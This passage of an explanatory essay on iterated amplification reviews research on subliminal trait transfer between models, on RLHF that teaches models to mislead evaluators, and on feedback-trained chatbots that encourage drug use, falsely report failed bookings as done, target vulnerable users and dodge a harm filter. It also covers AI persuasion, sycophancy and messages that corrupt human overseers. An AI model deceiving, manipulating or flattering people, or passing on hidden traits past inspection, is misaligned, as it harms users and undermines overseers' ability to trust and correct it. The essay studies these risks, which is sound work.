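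Engineers have M2's draft, so they can compare it with H's final report without needing a detector. The 2023 Mechanical Turk study measured the longest run of text that each summary shared with the original abstract, and engineers could measure H's borrowing in the same way. But this would miss the borrowing if H reworded the draft line by line and kept its order, topics and conclusions. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggested labels adopted most of them, and comparing wording wouldn't reveal that influence, because people choosing from a fixed list use the same words with or without suggestions.

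### Words people pick up

People also repeat AI phrasing when they aren't looking at AI text. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) examined podcasts and 360,445 academic talks on YouTube for words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve". It estimated how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by using a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparison series that follows the word's frequency before ChatGPT's release. After the release, speakers used "delve" more often than the control predicted. A placebo test, which checks how often the method finds a gap that large where there should be none, gave a probability of 0.01. "Comprehend", "boast" and "swift" also became more common.

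This method doesn't classify individual talks as AI-written, so it avoids the detectors' errors. But it can't distinguish a lecturer who has absorbed the word from one reading a script that ChatGPT wrote. The similar result for podcasts, where speech is more spontaneous, suggests that scripts aren't the whole explanation.

Participants will find AI text hard to avoid outside the scheme. ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing* reports that the Pew Research Center ran a detector on 10,000 webpages collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them, and in 35% of those published since ChatGPT's release. When H looks up rice farming without M1's help, some of the pages H reads may come from a similar model. Detection also gets harder as people's style changes, because a classifier trained on human summaries written before ChatGPT could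 mistake newer human writing for AI text.

It would matter if M2 acquired M1's dispositions along with its phrasing, including dispositions that no reader could find in the text. Copied phrasing alone, such as saying "delve" too often, would hardly matter.

### Whether traits travel with the text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that this can happen between models, and called it subliminal learning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, summarise the main experiment, which has four steps:

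1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a standing instruction saying that it loves owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, a task unrelated to owls.
3. A filter discards any output that refers to the trait, leaving only numbers.
4. They train a "student", another copy of the same original model, on the remaining numbers without showing it the instruction.

Student models trained this way named the owl as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Teacher models trained to behave badly also passed on that behaviour, even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

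The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model, meaning the same weights before the extra training. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who worked on the experiment, said the numbers carry something like a fingerprint of the model. A preference for owls slightly alters which numbers this particular model writes, and learning to write those numbers partly recreates the preference. A theorem also shows that if the student starts from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, can't make the student worse by the measure on which the teacher was trained.

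Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts mostly as a fixed shift in the teacher's internal activity, and that training on the numbers gives the student nearly the same shift. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Other models represent the same ideas differently, so they learn little from the numbers.

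Whether AI text in H's answers meets the shared-base condition depends on where the text came from. M1 and M2 would often start from the same base model, in which case drafts supplied by the scheme would meet the condition. Text from a chatbot that H uses in secret usually won't, unless the chatbot comes from the same company. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found weak transfer between different models. It also describes cases of stronger transfer, in which the teacher answered ordinary questions instead of writing numbers. Those answers contained faint traces of the teacher's preference, which people and AI judges could often spot.

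### How robust the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect matters much. LoRA reduces the computation needed for training by keeping a model's weights fixed and training a small set of added adjustments, whose "rank" limits how complex they can be. They found that traits passed on best at middling ranks and not at all when they trained the whole model. The effect also tended to disappear when the student's standing instructions during the test differed from those used in training.

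Feng and colleagues dispute the first finding. When they chose the best learning rate separately for each rank, the effect grew steadily stronger as the rank fell. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adjustment named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained student. Both teams agree that full training on a modest dataset passes on little or nothing, though Feng and colleagues found that full training can pass on the preference with vastly more data. Engineers who save money by training M2 with a small adjustment to a shared base would therefore take a greater risk than those who train it fully.

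Transfer also depends on the kind of trait. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that when the teacher was only instructed to have a trait, even simple preferences transferred meaningfully in just one of four models, and a claim such as "AI is superior to humans" didn't transfer at all. M1's bias towards spraying is closer to such a claim than to a fondness for owls. That is mildly reassuring, although the teachers trained to behave badly show that more than simple preferences can transfer.

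Over many rounds, even a partial effect can last. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to favour owls and passed the trait down ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained on numbers produced by the generation before. The teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, the first students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The unmodified base model never mentioned them in 300 attempts. After the first step, each generation kept about 90% of its predecessor's rate on average, so the trait faded roughly as an inherited error does in the toy recursion with w = 0.9 and no new error.

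Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains because the teachers' output passed the filter unusually well, so the trait might fade faster in other chains. Most worryingly, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls when they removed the model's default instructions, but its internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as the teachers'. When they added that shift to the untouched base model, it started mentioning owls even without the default instructions. Engineers who tested the tenth generation under conditions slightly different from its training might wrongly conclude that an inherited trait had gone.

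### Paraphrases, ratings and human editors

Ordinary prose can carry traits too. Gisler and colleagues had a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrase sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. They discarded any paraphrase that contained words linked to the animal or that a second model scored at 0.95 or lower out of 1 for faithfulness. The preference for dolphins was 19 percentage points higher in students trained on the remaining paraphrases than in students trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite animal. The preference for eagles was 11 points higher, and the preferences for wolves and elephants were only 2 or 3 points higher. The result for owls could have been chance.

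The effect was about as strong when the sentences insulted the animal. When a teacher model with a preference for dolphins faithfully paraphrased statements such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies, its student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. Reading the training data for signs of bias wouldn't have caught this. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each piece of text and testing that model directly for unwanted traits.

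In this experiment, a model reworded text it hadn't written. The nearest equivalent in an iterated scheme is H writing the climate report unaided and then asking M1 to polish the English. Every claim would be H's, and H could check and approve each sentence, but M2 might still pick up some of M1's traits if the two share a base model.

Participants who only give ratings may also bring AI influence into training. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student model trained only on its own writing, and a judge model with a hidden trait scored each piece. The trait reached the student through the scores alone, and the transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference between that judge's scores and another's. A labeler who secretly asks a chatbot which of two book summaries is better could conceivably pass on the chatbot's traits this way without submitting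 any AI text.

Nobody appears to have tested the opposite arrangement, in which a model writes the text and a person edits it before the next model learns from it, though this case matters most for an H who works from M1's drafts. Nief and colleagues describe an earlier team's research on number sequences that gives some idea of what to expect. That team traced the signal to places where teacher and student would have written different things next, and the effect vanished when training ignored those places. An editor who rewrites every sentence would replace many such choices, whereas H, who changed two words in the paragraph on rice farming, would leave nearly all of them.

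Researchers don't yet know whether the signal in ordinary prose is in the same kind of place. They could test this fairly cheaply by having some people lightly correct paraphrases from the dolphin-loving teacher and others rewrite them from memory, then training a student on each set. If the student picked up the preference from the corrected paraphrases but not from the rewritten ones, engineers would have a reason to let H read M1's drafts but require H to write the final report from a blank page.

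## Persuasion, and manipulation learned in training

Training on people's approval favours traits that sway H, whereas imitation training could pass any trait of M1's text to M2, whether or not it sways H. Whether the spraying argument that wore H down was bad luck or something to expect therefore depends largely on what the engineers rewarded.

### What each kind of training rewards

In imitation learning, H writes the climate report first, and engineers then adjust M2 to make that report more probable. Because the report is already written, M2's output during training can't change it, and being able to persuade H wouldn't improve M2's score.

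In approval training, M2 writes first and H rates the result, so M2's output can influence its own score. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of M2's replies are slick and the rest are plain, and that H approves 80% of the slick ones and 60% of the plain ones, although both kinds are equally accurate. If engineers train each new version to write like the approved replies, the odds of a slick reply rise by a third with each update. After ten updates, about two thirds of the replies are slick. This can happen without M2 planning it.

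Iterated imitation is less clear, because M2's replies affect what H writes in round three, and M3 learns from that. Two commenters on a forum disagreed about whether this gives the system an incentive to manipulate H. One of them considered the equation X = Amplify^H(X), which holds when a model gives the same answers as H does with that model's help. Changing the X on the left can bring the two sides closer by predicting H better, but so can changing the X on the right to give H replies that make H easier to predict, and a manipulated H might be very easy to predict.

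Iterated amplification adjusts only the X on the left and treats the replies H has read as fixed. The commenter thought many rounds might still put some pressure on the right-hand X, though much less, and was confused about how chasing a moving target differs from searching for a solution to the equation.

The other commenter couldn't see where an incentive to manipulate would come from. In the 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a short program played the part of H, and the model had no incentive to manipulate it. The training would have been identical if a person had given the same answers as the program, so the model would have had no incentive to manipulate the person either.

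The first commenter accepted this for the toy problems but also worried that a model that learns to predict H on a wide range of questions learns how H reacts to things, which is much the same knowledge a manipulator needs. The reply was that how much a model learns about people depends on its task. A model that helps design transistors will mostly learn about transistors, even with a person in the loop, while one that works on sales and marketing will learn a lot about people.

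The climate report falls somewhere between transistors and marketing. M2 has to learn about rice farming and also about which arguments H finds convincing, so it could become able to manipulate H even if training never rewards it for doing so.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, also separates ability from incentive in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It considers methods that use a helper system to help train or check a main system, and rates how likely the main system is to exploit the helper's flaws.

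| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on predicted human ratings | Medium | High | High |
| AI-assisted oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

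The ratings are subjective, and the helper is a machine-learning system rather than a person. For iterated amplification, the helper is the original imitator, and the main system is the imitator consulting copies of itself. FAR.AI rates the incentive as low because the imitator has a reason to avoid asking questions that would make its copies fail. It rates the ability as high because the imitator can probably identify its own weaknesses. It also warns that one bad answer could spread through the whole tree of questions.

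The low incentive plausibly carries over to a human H, who also has good reason to avoid asking for misleading replies. The high ability carries over less well, because M2's only information about H's weaknesses comes from what H has written.

### How approval gets into an imitation scheme

Even if engineers train every new model by imitation, H may still read text shaped by approval training, most likely from the assistant. A model trained only on H's first reports would be much less useful than a commercial chatbot, so engineers would be tempted to give H the chatbot, which has probably been trained by reinforcement learning on people's ratings. M2 would then imitate an H who had spent all day with a system tuned to please people.

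Approval can also affect which replies H sees. Suppose the system writes several drafts of each reply and shows H the one ranked highest by a scoring model trained on H's past ratings. Suppose also that one draft in a hundred is slick and misleading, and that the scoring model always ranks such drafts above the others. Even if the model that writes the drafts stays the same, H will see a misleading reply 1% of the time if it writes one draft, 15% if it writes 16, and 63% if it writes 100. Christiano's attacker deliberately used the same kind of selection by choosing the most favourable remark at each turn.

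Finally, some of the people a model imitates are trying to persuade. Language models learn from text that includes advertisements and campaign speeches, and H may argue hard for the report's conclusions because H wants somebody to act on them. M2 will learn to argue as hard as H does. In round three, H may ask M2 to assess spraying and get advocacy instead, even though no one rewarded M2 for changing anyone's mind.

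### Models that learned to win ratings

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings and score the first model's attempts, instead of having people rate every one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF made small language models more correct or only more convincing.

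Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They tried two reward models for this task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare replies from two models. In the programming task, the model got a reward if its program passed the two simplest available tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

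The researchers then hired 45 people to judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which were which, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
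|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers barely became more correct in any of the three cases. The evaluators hadn't reduced their effort, since they used their full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the later programs than the earlier ones.

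Before training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and their invented evidence was sometimes nonsense. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented statistics looked authoritative. Faulty programs became harder to read but passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. In one example, the program written after training passed 27% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58% for the one written before, but its flaws were harder for people to find.

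When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the main problem was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning. But engineers use amplification for tasks where they cannot score true correctness.

To estimate roughly how this would affect an iterated scheme, suppose that H passes on 41% of an assistant's errors before such training and 65% after it. In the toy recursion, the long-run error would rise from about 1.7 times e to 2.9 times e. H would probably do better than these evaluators, who had three minutes to read several thousand words, which nobody can do carefully. But the models were small even by 2024 standards, and a much more capable model may make errors that extra time alone would not be enough to find.

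Companies can also train models directly on user feedback, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with language models playing the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, and the researchers trained it towards its best-rated replies and away from its worst-rated ones.

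Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage users to take drugs or steal when they wanted to. A booking assistant learned to say it had booked a ticket when its booking tool had failed, since users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it. In conversations about politics, a chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed.

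In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users open to manipulation, with backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour with them, while behaving well with everyone else. It still did so when the backgrounds didn't say that the users were gullible. The model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the habit of flattering people or agreeing with them when they are wrong.

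Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. This had little effect on the therapy chatbot's behaviour, even when the examples made up to three quarters of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so anyone relying on those scores would have thought the remedy had worked.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, though none of the versions they tried was clearly best. With the filter, the booking assistant stopped lying about tickets to avoid bad ratings and started using a less obvious method. It talked people out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

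These results show what behavior training can produce when some users reward it, but not how often real users would reward it. Williams and colleagues simulated all their users, and they call the feedback in one of their settings unrealistic. They also expect paid raters to be harder to target than users, because a model normally has no information about the person who will rate its output. Without that information, it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

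H wouldn't have this protection, because H spends hours asking M1 questions that reveal what H knows, worries about and tends to skip. In a scheme with 50 participants, that vulnerable 2% would be one person. An assistant trained on ratings might treat that person differently from the other 49, so an engineer who tried it would probably see nothing wrong.

### How far a conversation can move people

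Simulated users can't show how strongly an AI system can influence a real person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) measured this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The systems included recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and were told to persuade by giving information.

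| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems shifted people's views by about 13 points on average. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. The debaters had prepared for hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the gap.

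Speed and volume explain much of the AI systems' advantage over the debaters. The systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the systems to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the systems were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups this number closely tracked how much people changed their views.

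The number of accurate claims tracked persuasiveness less closely. People were also almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up. Their ratings of whether this had happened had almost no correlation with the share of false claims. This may be the study's most worrying result for H, who relies on a fast assistant for large amounts of information, because the most persuasive replies looked like the long, fact-filled replies that make an assistant useful.

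In the fourth experiment, the effect extended to a small amount of real money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to an AI system gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

Most of the influence had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level not distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI systems nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

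The coaching is also relevant to iterated training because the debaters' writing moved towards the AI's. In two four-hour sessions, 43 debaters practised against the AI system that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but they weren't significantly more persuasive. A model trained to imitate them would have learned this denser style from people, without any reward for persuasion.

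### Flattery and warnings

H may also come to rely on M1 because it's pleasant to work with. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week trial in which Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a flattering AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. The people given an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day.

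Compared with the neutral group, people who used the flattering AI became more inclined to seek advice from it relative to friends or family. The gap between the two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. They also felt increasingly understood by the AI over the three weeks, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. They didn't become more certain of their views than the neutral group or lose intellectual humility. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 55% chose to continue with the flattering one.

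These effects are modest, and they concern personal advice rather than reports on emissions. Still, an H who asks M1 instead of a colleague misses a chance to hear objections from someone who hasn't been exposed to M1. If engineers let participants choose their own assistant, many may choose one that agrees with them.

A single conversation can affect judgement more directly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a flattering model made people feel about 1.1 points more in the right about a personal conflict, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, than a non-flattering model did. The first effect was larger in people with more favourable attitudes to AI. Beck and colleagues found that such people also left more of an AI's errors uncorrected.

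One precaution is to tell participants what to watch for. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a flattering chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner throughout the chat. One banner said only that the chatbot was AI. A second added that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong, and a third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

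The two fuller warnings made people trust the chatbot less and think it less objective, but didn't significantly change how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. The title slightly overstates this, because the results are compatible with the fuller warnings reducing people's sense of being in the right by up to about 0.2 standard deviations, and the team had set 0.15 as the smallest effect of interest before the experiment. No group used a non-flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much of the flattery's effect remained.

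Even so, engineers shouldn't take a participant's scepticism as a sign that the influence has gone. H might truthfully say they trust M1 less after a briefing and still write the same report.

### From survey-takers to participants

None of these people were participants in an iterated scheme, and H differs from them in important ways. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI systems to persuade, whereas M1 would be told to help. A briefed participant also knows that M1 is a model, while the people in those experiments weren't told whether they were talking to a person. H can look up a claim before using it, and has much more time than the 14 minutes or the three-minute limit in those experiments. A model that learned only by imitation, with no selection of its replies, should be less of a threat than any system in these experiments.

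Knowing the subject may help people resist AI persuasion a little. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people with relatively low knowledge of an issue and 5.4 points among those with relatively high knowledge. But most of the lead remains, and H asks M1 for help precisely on subjects H doesn't know well.

Paying evaluators for accuracy is weak protection against misleading answers. The evaluators hired by Wen and colleagues earned more when they were right, but they still approved more wrong answers after the model was trained.

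A temporary change in H can become a lasting feature of M2, even if the influence on H decays over several months. H's opinion of spraying might return to where it started by next spring, but engineers will have recorded the report on the afternoon H wrote it. M2 therefore learns from a report written a few minutes after the conversation, when the influence was close to its strongest.

H talks to an assistant every working day, and this repetition could strengthen the assistant's influence. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effects months after people's conversations ended, and say researchers still need to test whether regular conversations sustain or compound them. In the three-week trial, some effects grew and others stayed flat. Neither study followed people whose AI system learned from their answers between conversations.

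### Training people to resist

If warnings do little, practice might do more. Davidson (2023), in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, proposes finding out how AI systems manipulate people before they do it in earnest. The procedure has four steps:

1. In a secure setting, engineers train a "persuader" to convince people of statements, some true and some false, whose truth the engineers already know.
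2. An "analyser" studies the conversations and describes the techniques that worked, in terms people can understand.
3. Engineers train simpler "detector" models to recognise those techniques.
4. The detectors warn people during real work, and engineers reward models for avoiding the techniques.

Engineers would repeat this for every new generation of models. They would never use the persuader outside the secure setting, so in principle the detectors would already recognize techniques that the deployed models had not yet learned. People could also learn to spot these techniques.

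Davidson distinguishes symmetric techniques, which work almost as well for falsehoods as for truths, from asymmetric ones, which work much better for truths. Deductive reasoning is meant to be asymmetric. The distinction helps in judging H's agreement. When H notices a technique that appears three times as often in arguments for false conclusions as in arguments for true ones, H should divide the odds that the conclusion is true by three.

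Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI systems persuaded people mainly by making many claims, and that false claims worked about as well as accurate ones. That makes volume a symmetric technique, but a detector that flagged every long, fact-filled reply would flag most of what H needs. After a filter blocked the simulated booking assistant's lies, the assistant learned to steer people in a way that was harder to detect. Rewarding models for avoiding known techniques could likewise favour techniques that nobody has listed yet.

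Davidson doesn't expect the method to work for superintelligent systems, whose techniques people may not be able to understand. An AI system might also use a trick in deployment that it never used in testing, or mislead by omission. For example, a model could try to discredit a group by never mentioning anything good about it, and no single reply would look manipulative.

Wei Dai, who pressed Christiano on patient persuasion, asked in the comments whether the method works for philosophy. The persuader needs statements that people know to be true or false, and philosophy has few of those. Some tricks may work only on philosophical questions, so training on other subjects wouldn't reveal them. Lukas Finnveden replied that people could learn good habits of reasoning on questions with checkable answers, then apply them to other questions. He pointed out that humans must have got better at philosophy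 in roughly this way, since evolution selected them for practical success. Dai thought this might help but suspected that philosophical reasoning is partly a different skill. In the climate report, H could practise on rainfall forecasts with known outcomes, but not on how much risk to impose on future generations.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, compared the research to making viruses more dangerous to study them. If it found techniques that worked reliably and didn't require superhuman intelligence, criminals and political operatives could use them too. He doubted anyone could teach the public to resist such techniques without revealing them. He also suggested that people probably resist most tricks of roughly human quality, because they evolved alongside skilled human deceivers. If he's right, early models may find little that works spectacularly well, and the method would matter most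 for later models, where Davidson expects it to become less reliable. Commenter David Johnston thought others might develop such technology anyway, in which case the research would add less danger.

Dearnaley also asked how people would keep other AI systems from learning the techniques from them. This would be hard in an iterated scheme, because the next model learns by imitating the people who had the training. If H has learned to recognise a misleading argument and rejects it in the report, M2 may learn to reject such arguments too. But if H's written work explains how the trick works, M2 also learns how to use it.

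## Messages that corrupt a participant, and limiting what each person reads

Davidson's detectors can warn H only about known techniques. Christiano also hoped to protect against messages that nobody has found yet, by limiting how much any one person reads.

Christiano was worried about messages that corrupt a person, which he considered worse than persuasion. After an afternoon with the spraying argument, H recommends a bad budget but is still trying to write a good report. A corrupting message, which Christiano calls an "attack", makes a person stop cooperating or judging soundly. It could be a clever argument for sabotaging the project, a blackmail threat, or a phrase that disrupts human judgement in the way that a few altered pixels can make an image classifier mislabel a picture. H could also come across one by accident, with no attacker involved.

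Christiano gives no real example of a message that would corrupt a careful person. He reasons from computer security, where complicated systems usually have many vulnerabilities, and he expects people to have them too. The persuasion experiments don't settle whether he is right, because they measured opinions about policy and small gifts to charity, which are very different from sabotage.

If such a message exists, an accurate imitator of H will share H's weakness to it, and better training would only make the imitator reproduce that weakness more exactly. This can happen even if H never saw the message during training, because M2 may learn enough about how H responds to arguments to reproduce the failure.

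### How one failure reaches other copies

Suppose H asks a copy of M2 to summarise a web page about aerosols, and a corrupting message on the page makes the copy stop cooperating. The copy can then repeat the message in its summary, which H reads, and in questions to other copies, which have the same weakness because they are the same model. If H repeats the message in the report, engineers will train M3 on it.

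This has many chances to happen in a large scheme. If a copy goes wrong once in a million exposures, the chance of at least one failure in n exposures is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. That is about 1% for ten thousand exposures, 10% for a hundred thousand and 63% for a million.

By the forum commenter's count of 2ⁿ − 1 people, the group behind the twentieth model has just over a million members. Engineers never run that group in full, but the model learns to give the answer the group would give. If every member has one such exposure, and one corrupted member is enough to corrupt the rest, that answer is more likely than not to be corrupted.

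### What voting can fix

Christiano calls reducing chance failures "reliability amplification." He imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn, and he wants to combine copies of himself into a group that acts on such an urge on only one day in a billion.

In his method, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it finds acceptable, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each copy fails independently once in a million decisions, two of the three will fail together about three times in a trillion. Over a million decisions, the chance of a bad outcome falls from 63% with one copy to about three in a million with three, but the method requires at least three times as much computation.

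In that best case, two sound copies can always agree on a good proposal and outvote an unsound one. In practice there may be many good ways to write the climate report. Christiano gives the example of copies that each pick at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If they can't recognise each other's good answers as good, voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1%. Voting also fails if the unsound copy is much cleverer than the others, since it can propose something with a flaw they can't see.

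Voting can't remove a weakness that every copy has, or correct a drift they all share. If one message in a million corrupts every copy that reads it, three copies reading the same message will fail together, and the chance of at least one failure in a million messages is 63% again. If the message corrupts each copy only 90% of the time, voting makes things worse, because a majority will fail 97% of the time. A commenter on Christiano's post noticed this problem and realised that Christiano had meant to deal with it separately.

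Fifty human participants would probably do better here than fifty copies of M2, because they have different memories and weaknesses. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper about using AI agents for safety research, argues that shared weights, data and training processes may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones. According to an event report, *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis of the UK AI Security Institute also warned about correlated errors in AI research agents.

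People have weaknesses in common too. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) represents the human in such a scheme as a function that assigns probabilities to the possible answers to each question, because people answer somewhat at random. Asking often enough can correct for the randomness. But if people are systematically wrong about a question, asking again produces the same wrong answer.

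In a comment elsewhere, Irving suggests imagining amplification or debate without shortcuts, with people answering every question in the tree. If shared biases make even that full calculation unsafe, the problem arises before the choice of training method matters, though some methods may still withstand some kinds of bias. One bias that concerns him is that people love being optimistic about new safety schemes, since many organisations plan to use these methods to supervise AI that does safety research. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* reports a finding by his colleague Konstantinos Voudouris that debate can backfire when debaters exploit systematic biases in their judges.

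### Splitting a query until nobody reads anything complex

For weaknesses that all copies share, Christiano proposed security amplification, which aims to make the group harder to corrupt than its members. It has four steps:

1. The group breaks a complex query into simpler ones and keeps going until the pieces are too simple to divide.
2. Each copy sees only small pieces, so no copy reads the whole query or follows the whole line of reasoning.
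3. Engineers search the simple queries that remain for any that corrupt a person.
4. They train a new model to imitate the group, build another group from copies of that model, and repeat.

The plan depends on the simplest corrupting message being more complex than the simple pieces that messages are finally split into. If it is, the group can break a dangerous message into harmless parts, and an attacker has to find a more complicated message that stays dangerous after the splitting. Christiano wants every round to multiply the difficulty of finding one. If each round makes it ten times harder, eight rounds will make it a hundred million times harder.

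He calls his splitting procedure meta-execution. Suppose the climate project receives a twelve-page letter in favour of spraying. The copy in charge sees only "a letter with contents [red]", where [red] is a pointer, a label for something the copy hasn't opened. The copy can open the pointer, start a new copy, send a copy a question containing pointers, or give its answer and stop. Every action uses part of a fixed budget.

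The copy in charge might start a new copy and ask it, "What does [red] recommend?" The new copy sees a list of twelve pages, each another pointer, and starts further copies to deal with them. At the lowest level, one copy reads a single sentence, or even a single word, and reports what it means. The copy in charge might get back the answer "that [blue] should pay for [green]", and so learn the form of the recommendation without reading any of the letter.

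Christiano tests the idea on an extreme case, an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". If a different copy handles each word, no copy sees the phrase in the letter, but a copy could still produce it by chance while writing its own message. Christiano therefore suggests that copies choose their wording partly at random, which makes it hard for an attacker to steer them into a particular unusual phrase. He accepts that nothing will help an agent that fails on a phrase as common as "one more".

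Few people would be corrupted by reading a single phrase, and a bad argument is a more realistic danger. Copies of the participant would judge the argument from an outline, by asking whether the claim behind one pointer follows from the claims behind two others. This does not solve the problem of arguments that are unreasonably compelling even in outline.

### When a smaller question is also a simpler one

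A short question can still be a dangerous one, so Christiano needed a measure of complexity other than length. Imagine asking him to make up a query at random, by any method that isn't actively malicious. Let µ(Q) be the probability that he comes up with the query Q. The complexity of Q is then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With base-2 logarithms, a query he would produce once in 1,024 attempts has a complexity of 10 bits. He would almost never produce carefully crafted manipulation this way, so its complexity would be very high.

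Half of the time, Christiano would use one particular method. He would make up a query, imagine the N subqueries it splits into, and pick one of those. Now take a subquery Q′ that could have come from several different queries, Q₁, Q₂ and so on. The probability of getting Q′ by this method alone gives a lower limit:

µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

The 2 is there because he uses the method half of the time, and the N because he picks one subquery out of N.

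The subquery is simpler than the original query if it is more probable. The formula guarantees this when the original accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the sum on the right. This means someone who sees only the subquery must have less than a 1 in 2N chance of guessing which query it came from. With 16 subqueries, the chance must be less than 1 in 32, or 1 in 2⁵, so the subquery has to discard about 5 bits of information about the original.

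While the group assesses the letter, for example, one copy might have to answer "How much rain fell in India in the summer of 1992?" The question could have come from a query about rice yields, reservoirs or volcanoes, so the copy can't tell that it has anything to do with spraying. A copy given the shorter question "Does the letter answer the objection about the monsoon?" can tell where it came from, and whatever made the letter dangerous may still be dangerous to that copy.

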